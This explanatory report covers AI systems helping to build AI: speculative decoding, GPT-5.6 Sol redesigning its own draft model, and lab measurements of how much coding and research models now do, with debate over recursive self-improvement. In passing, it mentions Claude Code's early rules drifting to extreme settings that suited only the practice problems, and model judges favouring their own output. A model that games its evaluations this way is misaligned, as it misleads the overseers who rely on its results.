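Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. If the weights in a group lie between −0.7 and 0.7, a program can divide each by a scale factor of 0.1 and round to a whole number from −7 to 7, which fits in four bits. A weight of 0.234 becomes 2, which stands for 0.2 when the model runs. A 32-billion-parameter model then needs about 16 gigabytes instead of 64, plus a little for the scale factors. Tang and colleagues used a four-bit Qwen3 model of this size to write documents for their experiments. AWQ, the method used to compress that model, runs sample text through a model to find the weights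 that matter most, then adjusts the scales so that those weights lose less in rounding.

| Method | Automatic steps | What people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Scoring the parts, removing the least useful, retraining | Which kinds of part may go, and the final size |
| Quantization | Setting the scale factors, rounding the weights | The number of bits, the sample text and the acceptable loss of accuracy |

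### Speculative decoding

A small model can also speed up a large one without replacing it. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, described the following procedure:

1. A small draft model proposes the next k tokens, one after another.
2. The main model reads all k together and calculates its own probabilities at each position, in a single pass.
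3. Starting from the first proposal, the program accepts each token with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is at least q. Here p is the main model's probability for the token and q is the draft model's.
4. At the first rejection, the program discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the words to which the main model gave more probability than the draft did. If it accepts every proposal, the main model adds one more token.

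This saves time because producing text is usually limited by how fast the chips can read the weights. Checking several tokens requires reading them only once, so it takes about as long as producing a single token.

The weather example shows why the answers don't get worse. If the teacher is the main model and the untrained student is the draft, the program always accepts "sunny", accepts "rainy" 75% of the time (0.3 ÷ 0.4) and accepts "windy" half the time. In total, it accepts 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 80% of proposals. It replaces the other 20% with "sunny", the only word to which the draft gave too low a probability. The final frequencies are 60%, 30% and 10%, the same as the main model's.

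If each proposal has the same chance α of acceptance, the pass always yields one token, yields a second with probability α, a third with probability α², and so on:

expected tokens per pass = 1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and k = 4, this gives 3.36. The draft model takes time too, so beyond some point longer guesses reduce the speedup. If each draft token takes 5% as long as a pass of the main model, proposing four tokens makes generation 2.8 times as fast and proposing eight makes it 3.1 times as fast, but proposing twenty makes it only 2.5 times as fast.

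Acceptance rates in the original experiments ranged from 53% to 82%, according to *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026), so 80% is near the top. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured 54% when a 1-billion-parameter model drafted for a 7-billion-parameter model, which would yield about 2.1 tokens per pass with four proposals. Speeding up one user's answer is also easier than serving more users with the same chips, because checking tokens that the program then rejects wastes arithmetic. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that, at 80% acceptance, throughput at a fixed cost per token would rise by 66% for Llama 3 70B and double for Llama 3.1 405B.

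### How GPT-5.6 Sol improved its own draft model

The best draft model is hard to choose by reasoning alone. A larger one guesses better but takes longer. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) argues that the number of tokens the main model accepts is a better guide to a draft model's value than its skill at predicting text. Engineers compared five drafting methods for vLLM (2026), an open-source serving project, and found that the gains depended on the model and the kind of request.

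But the number of accepted tokens is easy to measure, so the problem suits automatic search. *Super Apriel* (2026) describes an open example, which counts as machine-searched by the definitions used so far. The developers stored text from the main model once and used it to estimate the acceptance rates of many possible draft models, without having those models generate anything. A simple statistical model then predicted the rates for designs they hadn't tried.

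OpenAI gave the job to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the draft would assist. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft's architecture, changing its size, structure and features. It also started and monitored the draft's training runs, intervening on its own when hardware failed or training became unstable. OpenAI reports that the resulting improvements raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%.

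It doesn't give the draft model's size or acceptance rate, but the formula shows roughly what a 15% gain would require. With four proposals, going from 3.36 to 3.87 tokens per pass would mean raising the acceptance rate from 80% to about 87%. Some of the gain could instead come from a faster draft model with the same acceptance rate.

OpenAI set the goal and Sol proposed the designs, so the draft model's new architecture is machine-generated. The post doesn't mention who approved it for use. The draft model is a relatively safe part of the system to let a machine design, because the main model checks every token it proposes. As long as the checking code works, a badly designed draft model makes answers slower but not worse. A mistake in a distilled model can make answers worse, because that model writes them itself.

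### Routing, batching and caching

Sol also helped to tune how requests are spread across servers, since even a fast model can waste money if some machines are overloaded and others idle. OpenAI sends each request to a region according to geography, free capacity and type of chip. Within a cluster, it chooses a machine based on load, the length of the text and whether the machine already has the relevant cache (stored calculations for earlier tokens). Sol analyzes the traffic, looks for imbalances that engineers had missed, tests new routing rules and keeps adjusting them. OpenAI says this "dramatically reduced" the cost of serving but gives no figure.

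Each machine has its own settings, such as how many requests it processes in a batch. A larger batch shares one reading of the weights among more users, but their caches fill up memory and each user may wait longer. The best balance is different for a long document with a one-line answer than for a short request that produces pages of code. Engineers couldn't systematically test all the combinations, so they relied on broad rules of thumb. They now use Sol to analyze actual workloads, generate candidate settings and test them for each kind of use.

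OpenAI's models continued this kind of work in the next generation. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that Ultrafast mode generates tokens up to eight times as fast as standard mode, and credits both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and optimizations by OpenAI's models. Harris writes for Nvidia and doesn't say how much each contributed.

A published experiment shows more clearly how people and models can divide such work. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code write rules for how much computation to use on a mathematics problem. The rules determine when to start another attempt, continue one, abandon it or answer. The researchers had stored 128 attempts per problem from each of four small Qwen3 models, so they could test new rules without running those models again. The search ran for five rounds, took 160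 minutes and cost $39.90. At one setting, the resulting rules used 69.5% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 64 complete attempts, with the same average accuracy.

Majority voting is a wasteful baseline, and some hand-written rules also save many tokens. Claude Code's rules still gave the best peak accuracy in five of eight comparisons. But the researchers first had to restrict its choices, because in early trials it wrote rules with up to ten adjustable settings and drifted towards extreme values that suited only the practice problems. They required every version to have one adjustable setting, from which its program calculated all the others.

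## The development process: what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured

Speeding up a kernel or a draft model is one of thousands of jobs in building a language model. Others include connecting the data to the training code, restarting crashed runs, working out why a score fell, and deciding which ideas are worth an expensive experiment. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published figures on how much of this work their models now do.

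Much of the interest in these figures comes from the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor, which then does the same. None of the three companies claims to have reached it. A weaker version, in which models help people build the next models faster, is already under way, but the size of the speedup is disputed. In January, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warned that the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

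### Anthropic's code

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code it was merging, or adding to the shared version that the company runs. The figure counts only lines merged into production, so it leaves out scripts and experimental code. With those included, Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits.

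The 80% is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines. The other 20% also includes code that ordinary programs generated, so people typed less than a fifth of the total.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

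Some of the extra code is also for jobs that nobody would otherwise have started. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes are useful, but they don't shorten the development of the next model by four years.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated what 8 times the code implies for research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he calculates, standard economic models all imply that a researcher's effective output has more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about the quality and concision of the code is doubtful. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding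 would then only double the number of projects, and so double the code. It would produce 8 times the code only if coding had previously taken seven-eighths of their time. More likely, each project now comes with more code. One reader who replied to Kwa described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

Engineers set the goals for this code and direct the work. Claude reviews proposed changes before they merge, and according to Anthropic's analysis, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site. People also review the code, but Claude writes it faster than they can read it, so human review has become a bottleneck.

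### Success rates and next steps

Anthropic also uses Claude to judge how often Claude Code succeeds. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Model judges tend to favor their own output, which could inflate these rates, but this is unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

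Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had started on an unproductive detour. It gave Claude models the session up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the model's suggestion against what the researcher did. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

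The 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when the person had gone astray. On 127 other moments, when the person's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every decision were like one of these two groups, and a share w of them were detours, the model would win

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of all comparisons. That passes 50% only when w is above 0.68, so the model would come out ahead only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' moves were mistakes. The comparison between models is fairer, because they all faced the same moments. Each percentage has a sampling error of about 4 points, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real.

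Anthropic's most impressive result is from an experiment in which agents ran a whole project. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The measure was the share of a performance gap that the method closed:

gap closed = (score achieved − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

The strong model's best score is the one it reaches when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers took about a week to close 23% of the gap between the weak model's score and that best score. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. If the weak model scored 60 and the strong model's best score were 80, closing 23% of the gap would mean scoring 64.6, and closing 97% would mean scoring 79.4.

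People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two researchers, though at a price many laboratories would pay. The more serious limitation is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. The same problem has occurred with architectures and training tricks found on small models.

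Anthropic has since tried to measure the share of its research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report this share, along with how well people oversee agents and how a company divides its computing power. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. The measure weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% can be much lower than the 80% because Claude can write nearly all the code for a task that a person leads.

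### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures agents' effort by their total running time, including that of agents started by other agents, and counts eight hours as one agent-workday. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'.

A researcher who leaves three agents running for a full working day therefore adds three agent-workdays, even if the agents achieve nothing. According to The Rundown AI, researchers averaged 5.7 agent-workdays each in October, and the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in August. These figures are a good measure of how much OpenAI relies on agents, but not of what it gets from them.

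To find out what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted the tokens they produced using a classification from Epoch AI, which divides AI research and development into six phases:

| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving |
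| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment and other people's work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure, which belongs under Build. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

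However, token counts can understate an agent's role in planning. If an agent wrote 50,000 tokens of code and 200 tokens recommending the next experiment, planning would be 0.4% of its output even if the researcher followed the recommendation. Better evidence that people still plan is OpenAI's direct statement that people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

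A classifier also estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. Over the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's update in November counted only unassisted successes:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
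| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks changed over this period, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, in addition to having better agents. Success also varies a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rewritten kernels are a striking success at inference coding, but they don't show that agents are reliable at it.

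Some of OpenAI's less formal evidence is more persuasive. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that they moved to. Nobody had a reason to push these numbers down, so the declines are hard to explain unless agents were solving real problems.

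### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, close to Anthropic's figure, but that it had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). The report adds that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

It also gives a second, much lower figure for code. Models made 11.9% of code changes autonomously, meaning that no person steered or contributed to the work. A change is a single submission and may contain any number of lines. For example, a team might submit ten changes of 100 lines each, with a model writing one of them alone and 80 lines of each of the others under an engineer's direction. The model would have written 82% of the lines, but only 10% of the changes would be autonomous.

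The finding about acceleration is based on an internal index of model capabilities, which had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more computing power and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to say the opposite when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, but he meant the weaker version, in which AI helps to build its successors. The News International reported on the interview, published on 29 November, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

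Both statements could be true. The interview came later, and agents were improving quickly. A steady trend also doesn't prove that AI contributes nothing, because progress might have slowed without it as easy improvements ran out. But a company has reasons to sound careful in a safety report and impressive in an interview. Only the report's statement comes with a measurement, so it deserves more weight until Google publishes a newer one.

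### Amdahl's law

It may seem odd that a laboratory could automate most of its coding and see no clear change in its progress. The explanation is a rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If a step takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and agents take over all the coding:

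| Step | Before | Coding 10 times as fast | The same, with twice as much code to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and designing the experiment | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Coding | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Reviewing the code | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Waiting for training runs | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Interpreting the results | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total days | 100 | 73 | 83 |
| Overall speedup | – | 1.37× | 1.20× |

Machines now write 100% of the code, but the project is only 1.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time and review stayed at 10 days, the project would be 1.43 times as fast. To double the project's speed with agents 10 times as fast as people, the laboratory would have to hand them steps that take 56% of the time.

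The law assumes that the work stays the same, and researchers can partly get around it by changing the work. Better kernels shorten training runs, and a team that can produce code with little effort can run several small experiments while it waits for a large one. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. The company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents can't explain the whole increase.

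How much the bottlenecks slow research is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observes. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, interprets this as requiring work to go about 40 times as fast. It calls that figure hard to believe and gives a guess of about 5 times instead.

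Amdahl's formula may explain why the estimates are so far apart. Doubling the overall speed requires making human work 40 times as fast if that work takes up 51% of the time, but only 5 times as fast if it takes up 62.5%. Nobody has measured that fraction precisely, and a modest error in it greatly changes the required speedup.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure the overall effect by having staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. When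 METR included models from all developers, the estimated speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's public report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less certain and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

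Anthropic's speed-up could also have happened without help from AI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's jump came in late 2025 and may be the same effect, only later. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The earlier case at OpenAI is a good reason to doubt the 80%, though Anthropic's redactions prevent a proper test.

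### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that depends much less on anyone's judgment. The company tested 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of its own code held out of training. For each model it reported the log-perplexity (the average loss per token), measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

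This is surprising because scaling laws predict the reverse: steady growth in computing power should bring smaller and smaller improvements.

The ratio is so high partly because the earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models became far more capable in that time, but mostly through training done after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. So a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss does not mean a sevenfold change in the speed of AI progress.

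Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the loss began to fall faster in February, but AI assistance is one possible cause. OpenAI's staff said that Codex helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, but that model came out in November, so those insights can't explain how the acceleration began. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the staff credited the ideas they discussed to people.

A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and could then apply two years of accumulated human research and a lot of unused computing power within a few months. This fits both the flat stretch and the sudden drop, and gw reasonably treats it as the default explanation. If it is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

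Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. But that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the earlier slope but could hardly have caused a break in 2026.

The broader capability indices don't show the same break. On 5 December METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, which would affect the indices but not the loss. The Swedish site Techkoll, which reported the suggestion in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), stresses that it is a hypothesis.

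Anthropic has also published a curve showing its models' loss falling over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development. Having a second company's record helps researchers see whether a change is specific to OpenAI. To separate AI's contribution from other causes, they would also need to know how much computing power and what data went into each model, and which improvements came from agents.
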